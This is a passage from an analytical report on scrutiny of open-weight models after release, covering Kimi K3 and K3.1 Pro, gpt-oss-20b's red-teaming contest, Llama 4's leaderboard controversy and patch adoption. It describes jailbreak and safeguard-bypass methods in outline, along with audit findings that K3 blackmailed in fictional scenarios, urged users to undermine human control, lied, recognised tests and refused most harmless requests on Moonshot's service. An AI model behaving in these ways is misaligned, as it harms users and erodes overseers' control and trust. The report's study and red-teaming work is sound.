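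These figures also show that the July assessment could reveal little about what K3 would be able to do after more training. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, and the unfiltered version's score on Moonshot's test rose from K3's 33% to 90.5% in about three months. Few outsiders have Moonshot's computing power or expertise, but those who do have been able to train the same weights since 27 July.

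Removing the data probably had less effect because it came late. UK AISI's favourable 2025 results for this method concerned models that never saw the dangerous material, whereas K3.1 Pro started from K3 and presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. Fine-tuning could also restore the missing material. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Protein models are very different from language models, so this is only weak evidence about K3.1 Pro.

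Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praised Moonshot's account of its hacking tests as unusually frank for a product launch, but warned that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights came out. Even with the weights, outsiders can't fully check the comparison with the unfiltered version, because the test is internal and Moonshot did not announce a release of that version. They can at least measure K3.1 Pro's hacking ability with public tests.

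Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is fairly permissive. If the frontier includes closed models, Moonshot could publish almost any model that a closed one already surpasses, even though the closed model has safeguards that the published one lacks. K3 would have easily met this standard.

The change may have been a delayed response to the July assessment, but Moonshot could have had other reasons. Governments and companies were increasingly worried about AI-assisted hacking, and a week before the launch China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware. That proposal probably came too late to affect the training, unless Moonshot knew about it in advance.

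### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI had staged the release of its language model GPT-2 differently in 2019, by size. GPT-2 wrote unusually convincing text for the time, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. The company published the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over about nine months, which gave researchers time to publish results between stages. At each stage, outsiders could fine-tune and examine real weights while OpenAI held back a stronger version. Moonshot instead let customers use K3 at full strength through an API but not examine its weights. A smaller version may lack the dangerous ability that testers are looking for, and testing through an API doesn't show what a modified model could do.

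### A game between a lab, defenders and attackers

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, mention GPT-2 as an early example of a middle course between publishing a model immediately and not publishing it at all. They used game theory to estimate how long a developer should wait before releasing a model that is good at finding software flaws. During the wait, only defenders would have the model, so they could repair their software before attackers got the same help. The study did not address how long outsiders need to test the model.

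In their game, the lab moves first and chooses one of three policies:

- Public release gives the model to defenders and attackers at the same time.
- Pre-release gives it to defenders at once and to attackers after a fixed number of weeks.
- Embargo gives it to neither.

A defender and an attacker then race to patch or exploit each software flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also study it to find the flaw. Each side can attempt one step a week, and a better model makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

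If a step succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. Landolt and colleagues estimated these probabilities for several models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Claude Mythos Preview. For a single flaw, and leaving aside attackers who study the patch, their estimates imply the following averages:

| Who has the newer model | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
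|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both sides get the newer model, both work faster, but the attacker's average lead grows from about one and a half weeks to three. If only the defender has the newer model, the patch comes out first, though the model doesn't shorten the time users need to install it. Landolt and colleagues therefore argue that defenders benefit from having a better model than attackers, and gain little when both sides improve together.

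The lab's payoff in the game is the defenders' welfare minus a penalty for every week it withholds the model from attackers. With two flaws to defend, the best policy for Mythos Preview was to give defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access. This reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under public release to 0.27. Anthropic did give selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser before the public could use the model.

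### How firm the figure of 168 days is

Landolt and colleagues present the general strategy with more confidence than the number of days. This is reasonable, because the best wait falls from 24 weeks to 12 if there is one flaw instead of two. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of flaws grows, so the game allows at most three, but real defenders face thousands.

The lab's loss from delay is also an assumption. In the main calculation, the lab loses as much from 20 weeks of delay as from one week of attacks on a single, completely unpatched flaw. Landolt and colleagues had no public data for this figure, so they chose it from the range in which the best policy is neither immediate release nor the longest possible wait. A larger loss from delay shortens the wait.

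Landolt and colleagues did not measure the weekly probabilities directly but had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play five kinds of security expert and estimate them from benchmark results. They then varied the estimates at random to allow for disagreement among the five simulated experts. Some period of exclusive access for defenders remained the best policy in 80% to 95% of these trials, depending on which new model the lab was releasing.

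The best-supported input is the time it takes to install patches, which averages about 63 days in industry data, though it will vary a great deal between products. The game lets defenders see exactly how far the attacker has got, which they can't do in reality.

### Applying the game to open weights

Before K3's weights came out, Moonshot opened the API to defenders and attackers on the same day, and its safeguards did not prevent hacking. In the game, this would count as a public release on 16 July, with no head start for defenders. Z.ai came closer to the game's pre-release with GLM-5.3, which it gave only to security partners for the first two weeks, but that is a small fraction of the game's 24 weeks. Even the 30 days in the American testing framework would fall far short.

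Some features of open weights make the case for a head start stronger than it is in the game. Landolt and colleagues based their estimate on a closed model and assumed that its abilities would stay fixed after release. Attackers with the weights can train the model further, just as Moonshot trained K3 further to produce K3.1 Pro. The game also ends after 48 weeks, but published weights remain available indefinitely.

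Competition weakens the case for waiting. The game has only one lab, so attackers cannot get an equally good model from anyone else. In reality, a rival may publish similar weights while a developer waits 24 weeks. By waiting, the developer would then lose customers without keeping the capability from attackers.

Defenders may also get some of this head start without a deliberate delay. UK AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a range that includes 168 days. Defenders can use the stronger closed models in the meantime. But attackers can use many of those models too if they get around the safeguards, so defenders don't have the exclusive access they have in the game.

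The game also leaves out the benefit of scrutiny. The lab chooses how long to wait at the start and learns nothing about its model while it waits, so it never has a reason to cancel the release. The 168-day figure therefore estimates how long defenders need to patch their software, not how long outsiders need to discover that a developer should not publish the weights.

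## What the public found after release

Outsiders reported flaws in gpt-oss, Llama 4, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro within three weeks of each release, and within two days for Llama 4. Most sent the models prompts and read the answers, which they could have done before release if the developers had given them access. Few changed the weights or studied the models' internals.

### The contest to attack gpt-oss-20b

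On 5 August 2025, the day it published the gpt-oss weights, OpenAI opened a public red-teaming contest with a $500,000 prize fund. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) invited researchers, developers and enthusiasts worldwide to look for new safety problems. The contest ran on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. It gave entrants 21 days and covered only gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two models.

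The organisers wanted subtle failures, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2025). Their list included deception, sabotage, data leaks and reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task. Each team could submit up to five problems, with enough detail for others to reproduce them. Judges from OpenAI and other laboratories scored the entries on severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility.

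More than 5,900 people took part in OpenAI's red-teaming challenge and over 600 teams competed, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by MCML, a German research centre whose team did well. That is almost ten people per team, so many of those who signed up probably never submitted anything.

The contest drew far more people than the three pre-release reviewers (METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang). But the reviewers had considered catastrophic misuse of gpt-oss-120b, while the contestants studied a smaller model and looked mainly for other kinds of failure, so the contest could not confirm or refute OpenAI's conclusion about biological weapons and hacking.

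### What the contestants found

One of the most detailed entries, *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025), came from a team at Northeastern University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The team first confirmed that gpt-oss-20b was good at refusing ordinary harmful requests. With the default settings, it complied with none of the 30 they tried. They then described five ways it failed.

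| Failure | Result | What the user must control |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing a numerical target and ignoring other instructions | Risky behaviour in about 70% of runs | The prompt |
| Confusion when rules conflict | Compliance with harmful requests rose from 3.3% to 44.4% | The prompt |
| Trusting reasoning because it looks orderly | An attack worked 55.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for an older attack | The full input, including the reasoning the model sees as its own |
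| Judging each step of a task separately | Harmful actions in 70% and 80% of runs in two scenarios | The full input |
| Repeating itself endlessly | 81% of 200 prompts | The settings for choosing each word |

The first failure could hurt people who intend nothing wrong. When the researchers asked the model to delete 90% of a set of files but spare the important ones, it often deleted important files to reach the target. It stopped doing this when they asked it to delete "most" of the files. The rate also depended on the file names, and was 10% with one naming scheme and 100% with two others. The overall figure of 70% appears to be the average of the three, so a different mix of file names would change it.

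Rewording the harmful requests alone raised compliance to 20%, so the conflicting rules account for only part of the rise to 44.4%. The endless repetition occurred when the researchers made the model choose the most likely next word every time. Developers usually allow some randomness, which makes such loops less common.

Only the repetition required control of a local copy, and none of the five failures required altered weights. But having the weights helped the team search for harmful answers. Its tool, Jailbreak Oracle, uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word to explore many answers the model might have given. The tool found harmful answers to 6.7% of the 30 harmful requests, while ordinary sampling had found none. Adding the tool to an attack already posted online raised the rate from 23.3% to 73.3%. Most API customers see only the finished answer and could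 not run such a search in full.

Other contestants focused on safeguards and on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. MCML's team studied weaknesses in safeguards that depend on the model reasoning about its rules. Holistic AI (2025), a company that worked with University College London, won $50,000 for comparing the model's flaws on its own with those that appear when it acts as an agent.

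Fifteen teams presented their work at a closing workshop in October. The software developer Nils Durner, one of the presenters, described the workshop in a blog post, *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. He highlighted a project by Charles Ye and Jasmine C., who found that gpt-oss-20b could treat rules invented by a user as its own reasoning about OpenAI's policy. They then recorded the model's internal activity and showed that it represented the invented text much like its own reasoning.

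The same weakness affected o4-mini, a closed model from OpenAI. An outsider could have discovered it in either model by sending prompts, but Ye and Jasmine C. needed the open model's weights to find out why it occurred. This is good evidence for the value of openness, since publishing one model's weights helped outsiders explain a fault in a closed model.

### Haste and errors in the entries

The deadline left Lin and colleagues too little time to finish one of their comparisons. They also noted two promising leads about the repetition that they had not been able to follow up.

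Durner received an honourable mention for an entry whose topics included "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse because it suspects it is being tested. Durner's later post, *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, corrected a chart in the entry, where a faulty baseline had reversed the direction of one result. Some other effects that had looked convincing disappeared under proper statistical tests. Durner also found that results varied widely between companies hosting the model, and even between runs, and thought it was hard to reach definite conclusions about gpt-oss.

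The number of submissions is a poor guide to the number of real flaws, because a prize for novelty encourages people to report surprising results, and some of those will be flukes. The judges also scored reproducibility, which must have removed some weak entries.

### What OpenAI did with the results

OpenAI promised to publish a report after the contest, along with a set of tests based on the findings it had validated. It is unclear whether OpenAI published either or changed gpt-oss-20b in response. Neither Durner nor Lin and colleagues mention a corrected version. When OpenAI released the gpt-oss-safeguard models on 29 October, it wrote that it had developed them with feedback from the open-source community, but did not make clear whether that included the contest.

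Weedon (2025), a specialist in online safety and red-teaming, had raised this problem in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, two days after the contest opened. Weedon welcomed the invitation to outsiders but wanted OpenAI to explain how it would choose which problems to fix, and whether findings would lead to real changes or only to documentation.

The contest also came too late to affect the release. OpenAI could have held it earlier without sharing the weights, since prompts alone could trigger several of the failures. OpenAI did not offer gpt-oss through its own API at launch, so there was no period when the model was available only through an API.

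### The other version of Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Maverick on 5 April 2025. In its announcement, Meta reported that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard also called Chatbot Arena. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into scores, much like chess ratings. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, 1417 put Maverick ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o and just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

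The version of Maverick that ranked second on the leaderboard was different from the one Meta had published. Users who tried the published version soon noticed that it performed differently, even with the instructions Meta recommended. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported their complaints on 7 April, two days after the release.

LMArena responded on 8 April by releasing more than 2,000 of the paired answers, with the users' votes. The answers showed that the experimental version of Maverick wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons, which voters may like even when the content is no better. It had already fallen from second place to fifth when LMArena adjusted its scores for style. LMArena then tested the published version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. Many models had nearly the same score, so the drop in rank makes the difference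 in score look larger than it was.

In the statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena wrote that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It thought Meta should have made clearer that the model was customised, and it tightened its rules, which had evidently left some room for dispute. Meta had used the word "experimental" in its announcement, so it had not hidden the difference completely, but few readers would have understood from this that they could not download the high-scoring model.

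Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that Meta had trained the models on test questions. He blamed the uneven results on hosting companies that needed a few more days to set up the models properly. This may explain some of the complaints, but not the leaderboard result, because LMArena had ranked a different model. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported.

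The flaw here was a misleading claim in Meta's documentation. People could discover it only by comparing the ranked model with the published one, which they could not do before the release. A hosted copy was enough for the comparison, so they did not need to download the weights.

### Testing the wrong model

Before Meta released Llama 4, the public voted on many candidate versions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about 2 million comparisons on LMArena and identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested there in a single month before the launch. They also found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the developer offered to the public. People therefore learned little from the votes about the model they would download, since even widespread testing before release does not help if it covers a different model.

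Singh and colleagues also objected to the number of versions developers tested. Every score contains some luck, so a developer that tests many equally good versions and reports only the best will usually get an inflated score. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could test several versions and that the advantage was small. It estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points, and that this gain would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its product.

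Maverick's score came from an experimental version rather than the released model, so it would have misled anyone who relied on it, even if LMArena may be right that luck adds little to scores. LMArena also wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the experimental version's place in the ranking.

The same mistake could occur in a safety review. If a developer keeps training a model after the review, or gives reviewers a version with different safeguards, the findings may not apply to the published weights. OpenAI tested a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b and considered it similar in ability to the released one, but readers could not verify this.

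### Llama 4 and long documents

Outsiders also quickly questioned Meta's claim that Scout could handle 10 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads. The website Fiction.live tested how well models understood complicated stories. With stories of 120,000 tokens, Scout answered 15.6% of questions correctly and Maverick 28.1%, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Decoder reported these results on 7 April.

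Some early tests were unreliable. The testing firm Artificial Analysis first gave Scout 36 points on its index of general ability, which was too low because the test didn't accept one way of writing answers to multiple-choice questions. The firm raised the score to 43 after it began accepting that format.

### The audit of Kimi K3

On 10 August 2026, 14 days after Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, Ajay Agarwal of Anzen Research published an independent safety audit. UK AISI and CAISI had measured how well K3 could attack computer systems, while Agarwal looked mainly at how it tended to behave. He compared K3 on Moonshot's service, which ran with a filter and step-by-step reasoning, to a copy hosted by the company Together, which ran with neither.

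| Test | Moonshot's service | Unfiltered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailed someone in a fictional scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Tried to persuade users to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Honesty when it had a reason to lie (1 is best) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Refused harmless requests | 70% | 4% |
| Refused harmful requests | 98% | 86.5% |

K3 looked safer on Moonshot's service but was much less useful. Agarwal attributed most of the refusals there to the filter, which often returned an empty answer before the model could respond. The other differences are harder to explain because both the filter and the reasoning setting changed. A company that runs K3 with reasoning on and no filter could get results that differ from both columns.

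K3 was not unusually bad compared with other models. In the blackmail scenario, DeepSeek V4-Pro misbehaved 98% of the time, GPT-4o 13% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never. K3 never misbehaved in two other scenarios, one about leaking information and one about letting someone die. But it often wrote that it recognised the situation as a test, including in 91% of the blackmail cases on the unfiltered copy. This makes it hard to predict how K3 would act if it believed the situation was real.

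The audit has other limits. Agarwal tested K3 in single exchanges without tools, although many customers use it as an agent. He used other language models to grade most answers, but he published the logs, so others can check much of this work. He asked Moonshot for a response on 6 August and had not received one when the audit came out.

OpenAI cut off Agarwal's access to its models for "prohibitive biological use". He had been using them for comparison and as graders, and some of the test questions concerned dangerous biology. Outsiders may depend on other companies for the tools to test a model, even when its weights are open.

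Agarwal's finding depended on the release more than any other described here, although he did not examine K3's internal numbers or train it further. Another company could host K3 without Moonshot's filter only because Moonshot had published the weights, so he could not have filled in the last column of the table while K3 was available only through an API.

Five days after Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, the safety organisation FAR.AI published *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026). In its tests, the model complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% once the testers had bypassed its safeguards.

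### Speed and coverage

The delays in this table run from the publication of the weights to the first public report or, for gpt-oss-20b, to the contest deadline.

| Model | Weights published | Finding | Delay | Kind of flaw | Were the weights necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 April 2025 | Users, 7 April | 2 days | Misleading claim | Only a copy of the published model |
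| Llama 4 Scout | 5 April 2025 | Fiction.live, by 7 April | 2 days | Overstated claim | No |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 August 2025 | Lin and colleagues, by 26 August | Up to 21 days | Weak safeguards and ordinary defects | For one failure in five, and for the search tool |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | Agarwal, 10 August | 14 days | Weak safeguards and ordinary defects | Yes, for an unfiltered copy |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | Struppek and colleagues, 9 November | 5 days | Weak safeguard | Not altered weights |

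These short delays are encouraging, but a table like this can include only flaws that somebody found, and it may miss those found late, after most people have stopped watching the model. The average delay would therefore make public scrutiny look faster than it is.

Many people who find weaknesses also find much the same ones. FAR.AI's report on DeepSeek V4-Pro, *Security Stress Test*, had described a weakness like the one in K3.1 Pro, in which a single piece of text got past the safeguards on many different requests. Confirming that a known weakness affects a new model helps anyone deciding whether to rely on its refusals, but it reveals little about the model's other faults.

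A model's size limits who can inspect it. Gpt-oss-20b needs 16 gigabytes of memory, and Lin and colleagues ran some of their tests on a gaming graphics card. K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, about 100 times as much. Holding them in memory would take at least 20 data-centre chips, each able to run gpt-oss-120b on its own. Kimi K3.1 Pro is no easier to run, with 3 trillion parameters according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Testers who use a hosted copy instead, as Agarwal did, can't be sure whether an odd result comes from the weights or the host's settings. Durner had this problem even with a small model. Testers may therefore inspect the most capable open models least thoroughly.

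Researchers give much of their attention to refusals, partly because they are easy to test. They can take harmful requests from a public collection, send them to a model and count how many it answers. Three of the five failures Lin and colleagues reported were ways to make the model do something it would normally refuse. The contest organisers tried to broaden the search by asking for examples of deception and sabotage, but they also rewarded novelty. Weedon pointed out that rewarding novelty drew attention away from known harms, such as sexual abuse material, misinformation and unhealthy attachment to chatbots. Contestants had little reason to check whether gpt-oss-20b had a familiar problem in Hindi or Swahili.

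A tester needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a fault that appears in one conversation in 10,000. The contest's 600 teams could have reached that number with 50 conversations each. But this holds only if every conversation is equally likely to reveal the fault. If the fault appears only in an unusual language or after hours of work on one task, thousands of short requests from the same public collections will probably miss it.

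## What a flaw found after release can still change

When outsiders find a flaw in an open-weight model after release, the developer can offer a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. The outcome therefore depends mostly on whether the people running the model want the correction. A company whose chatbot gives customers bad advice has good reason to switch, but a criminal who finds the old version useful will keep using it. With a closed model, the host can give every user a fix at once, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.

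### Dangerous capabilities

If a published model can help with a serious crime, every copy keeps that ability, even if outsiders later discover it. Withdrawing the weights doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. In April 2024, Microsoft released a language model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because it had missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face.

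Copies also multiply over time. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face that someone had modified to remove refusals. Other users had repackaged these into 8,164 compressed versions that are easier to run on ordinary computers, about 2.4 per modified model. One account that posted 936 of the compressed versions later disappeared from the site, but 10a Labs reports that copies persist elsewhere. The counts are approximate because a language model sorted the listings and nobody checked its accuracy.

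Tse and colleagues acknowledge that if a developer decides after release that a model is unacceptably dangerous, only "ecosystem-level responses" remain. For example, hosting companies can restrict access, and likely victims can improve their defences. A late finding can prompt both, even though it leaves the model unchanged.

### Weak safeguards

A new version with stronger refusals can still protect people who use the model through a company's product, although anyone with their own copy can keep the old version or remove the new one's refusals. A public chatbot's customers cannot choose or retrain the weights, so they get whatever safeguards the company installs. The company could also add a filter against a particular attack, such as the few lines of text that got past Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals. The filter would stop some casual misuse, though it would not affect people with their own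 copies.

A public report of a weak safeguard can also teach people how to exploit it. Someone who finds a flaw in a closed model can tell the developer privately and wait for a fix before publishing the details. With an open-weight model, they can still tell the developer first, but many copies will remain unfixed when the details are published.

### Defects that harm ordinary users

Finding a defect after release is more useful when the defect harms the people running the model or their customers, because those running it have a reason to switch to a corrected version. Before switching, they must check that the new version works in their product, and if they fine-tuned the old one, they may have to repeat that work. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications rely on a few open models, one unresolved flaw can cause failures in all of them.

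Users often stay with older versions. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) examined a sample of requests to hosted open-weight models from the last three months of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was still in use despite later Qwen releases, and newer DeepSeek models had not fully replaced DeepSeek-V3 and R1. A plausible reason is that companies had already tested the older versions and adjusted their prompts to them. The researchers caution that their data cannot show how quickly users switch. The newer models were also general upgrades, so people who ignored them were not necessarily ignoring a safety warning.

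UK AISI lists this stability among the benefits of open weights, since a provider cannot change or retire a model that somebody else has downloaded.

Retiring a hosted model does get people to act, though often late. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined 3,933 code changes that moved open-source applications off hosted models that had since been retired. Of these changes, 72% came after the old model had shut down. The median change came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the announcement. Some of the applications were not in active use, so a late change did not always mean a product had stopped working. Downloaded weights have no shutdown date, so their users don't face even this deadline.

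People who run models themselves may be slower still. Many use Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on their own machines. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily from February 2025 to February 2026 for publicly reachable Ollama servers. For each of five known security flaws, only 0.43% to 2.90% of the internet addresses with an outdated version upgraded in place. The newer versions they saw came mainly from new addresses replacing old ones.

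That figure probably understates how many people update. Internet addresses change often, so some operators may have updated and reappeared under another address. People who leave a server open to the internet are also probably less careful than most. The flaws were in Ollama, not in the weights, but someone who neglects a simple program update seems unlikely to replace a model, which takes much longer to download and test.

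Developers who build with machine-learning tools may also be slow to install security fixes. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) looked at downloads of Keras, a machine-learning library, after a release with critical security fixes. Versions from 2023 still had many more downloads than most newer ones. The researchers call this a hint of slow adoption rather than proof.

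### False claims

A false claim is the easiest of these flaws to correct, because nobody has to replace the weights. Outsiders can publish the correct information themselves, as LMArena did when it ranked the downloadable version of Llama 4 Maverick.

Correcting a false claim in a model's documentation helps people who have not yet chosen a model and lets others reconsider. The correction has less value if the developer relied on that claim when deciding to release the model. For example, if a later test disproves a developer's claim that its model adds little risk, the public learns that the release may have been a mistake but cannot reverse it. Uncorrected copies of the documentation may also remain on other sites.

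### What hosting services can do

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company rather than downloading them. The company can add a filter, install a corrected version or stop offering the model. Its decision then applies to all its customers, much as a closed developer's would.

OctoAI, a hosting company, had just begun offering WizardLM 2 when Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI published test results for the model in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. It had listed the model under a general name so that it could keep changing the version behind that name. This kind of arrangement means customers can receive a correction without doing anything.

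A developer may have to persuade many hosts to install a fix. Li and colleagues counted 23 providers offering DeepSeek-V3 and R1. They also found that models with the same name could behave differently across providers, so customers may struggle to tell whether a host has installed the fix. Customers who dislike a new restriction can move to another host, and some companies sell access to models that don't refuse requests.

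Sites that distribute weights have a similar problem. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people, which users had used to make pornography without those people's consent. Users archived the models before the ban took effect, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Removal can still make a model harder to find. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted, so a site would reduce the supply more by acting against a few such accounts than by pursuing the many people who remove refusals. Other users could eventually start producing the compressed copies instead.

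### Defenders and the next model

A finding made after release can still help people defend themselves against a capability that nobody can withdraw. If outsiders show that a model can exploit a certain kind of software flaw, companies can find and repair that flaw in their own systems, which protects them against every copy of the model, including modified ones. If the danger is biological, companies that make DNA to order can check the sequences customers request, a measure Tse and colleagues mention as part of a society's resilience to AI misuse.

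Defenders can also run the open model on their own computers to look for weaknesses. But Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that an attacker needs only one exploit to succeed, while a defender has to guard against every possible one. An attacker can also often tolerate failed attempts by an unreliable AI tool, but a defender may be unable to trust such a tool in an important system.

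The developer can use the finding in its next model, as Moonshot may have done with Kimi K3.1 Pro after government testers reported on K3. Other developers can also use the finding.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers keep monitoring a model after release to guide their later work. For downloaded copies, developers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as abuse of similar hosted models, tests of modified copies on public sites, and incident reports from others. They should also repeat the relevant safety tests whenever they make a material change to the training data, training methods, the tools the model can use, or how they release it.

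### How people fixed Heartbleed

The Heartbleed bug shows how much late discovery can achieve when most users want a fix and can install it. The flaw was in OpenSSL, free software that many websites used to encrypt connections. A visitor could send a server a short message, claim that it was much longer, and ask for it back. The server would return the message along with up to about 64 kilobytes of whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords or secret encryption keys. OpenSSL's programmers fixed the bug by making the software check the claimed length against the real one.

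OpenSSL's code was public, but the bug went unnoticed for about two years. The project released the faulty version on 14 March 2012 and disclosed the bug on 7 April 2014. A Google employee had found it first, and the security company Codenomicon found it independently within 12 days.

Website operators responded quickly to Heartbleed. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, estimated that 24% to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first. That share fell to 11.5% two days after disclosure and 3.1% by 4 June, which means operators fixed about 87% to 94% of the vulnerable sites in two months. The 100 most popular sites were all safe within 48 hours.

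Repairs slowed sharply after two weeks. On 24 April, 56% of the vulnerable machines were embedded devices, such as printers, firewalls and security cameras, and the owners of many of these probably had no way to fix them at the time. In November 2020, more than six years after the fix, the search engine Shodan still listed 204,878 vulnerable systems, according to *Heartbleed, BlueKeep and other vulnerabilities that didn't disappear* (Kopriva, 2020). Some of those listings may have been out of date.

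Direct warnings prompted more people to start fixing vulnerable machines. Durumeric and colleagues randomly divided the contacts for these machines into two groups and emailed one group first. Eight days later, 39.5% of the contacts in that group had begun to fix their machines, compared with 26.8% in the other. The researchers knew whom to email because they could find vulnerable servers by scanning the internet. Nobody can scan private computers for model weights, so a developer has no comparable way to find everyone with a defective copy.

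Disclosure also attracted attackers. The researchers found no attempts to exploit Heartbleed in network records from before the announcement, but the first came less than 22 hours afterwards. By the end of April they had seen attempts from 692 machines. The earlier records covered only a few networks and limited periods, so the researchers could have missed earlier attacks. Many of the later attempts came from services that test websites for the bug, so the increase overstates the number of attackers.

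A patch could not recover data that attackers had already taken. Sites needed new encryption keys in case someone had copied the old ones, but only 10% of the sites still vulnerable two days after disclosure replaced their security certificates within a month.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019) argues that disclosing software flaws usually helps defenders because patches are easy to make and distribute. It warns against assuming the same for AI research, where there may be no adequate defence, or people may not adopt one.

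### A simple model of late discovery

The following formula is the author's own illustration of why adopting fixes matters so much. It is not an established model or an estimate for any real release.

Expected harm = (1 − q) × h × [T + (1 − s)(H − T)]

The symbols mean:

- q: the chance that someone finds and repairs the flaw before release
- h: the harm per month if nobody has the fix
- T: the number of months from release to public discovery
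- s: the share of use that adopts the fix
- H: the number of months over which to count harm

All use of the model or program is exposed for the T months before discovery. For the rest of the period, only the share without the fix remains exposed. The formula multiplies the total by 1 − q because the flaw causes no harm if the developer repairs it before release.

Suppose h is 1, H is 24, q is 0.3 and T is 1. For software, Heartbleed suggests an s of about 0.9, which gives an expected harm of 0.7 × (1 + 0.1 × 23), or 2.31 units. For weights, an s of 0.1, which is a guess, gives 0.7 × (1 + 0.9 × 23), or 15.19. If nobody ever found the flaw, the expected harm would be 16.8 in both cases, so public discovery prevents 86% of the harm for software but only about 10% for weights.

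| Case | Software, s = 0.9 | Weights, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 2.31 | 15.19 |
| Better review before release, q = 0.5 | 1.65 | 10.85 |
| Faster public discovery, T = 0.5 | 1.995 | 15.155 |
| Publicity doubles the harm from unfixed copies | 3.92 | 29.68 |

Raising q from 0.3 to 0.5 saves 0.66 units for software and 4.34 for weights. Halving the time to public discovery saves 0.315 for software but only 0.035 for weights, because most people keep using the flawed weights after the discovery.

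The last row allows for attackers who learn of the flaw from the public report. For weights, the harm rises to 29.68 units, compared with 16.8 if nobody found the flaw. If the public learned of the flaw after half a month instead of one, the harm from the weights would rise by another 0.28 units, while the harm from the software would fall by the same amount. When publicity doubles the harm, earlier discovery helps only if the fix reaches more than half of all use.

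This is a poor argument for keeping flaws secret. Attackers may find a flaw without a public report, and the formula leaves out how a report helps defenders and developers of later models.

### The assumptions that matter most

The difference between the two starting results comes entirely from s, and its value for weights is the least certain input. If a fix to the weights reached half of all use, the expected harm would fall from 15.19 to 8.75. The formula also assumes that everyone who adopts the fix does so immediately, which is too optimistic even for software.

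For misuse, s should measure the share of harmful use that moves to the fixed version, not the share of users who install it. If 95% of users install a safer version but everyone who intends harm keeps the old one, s is close to zero.

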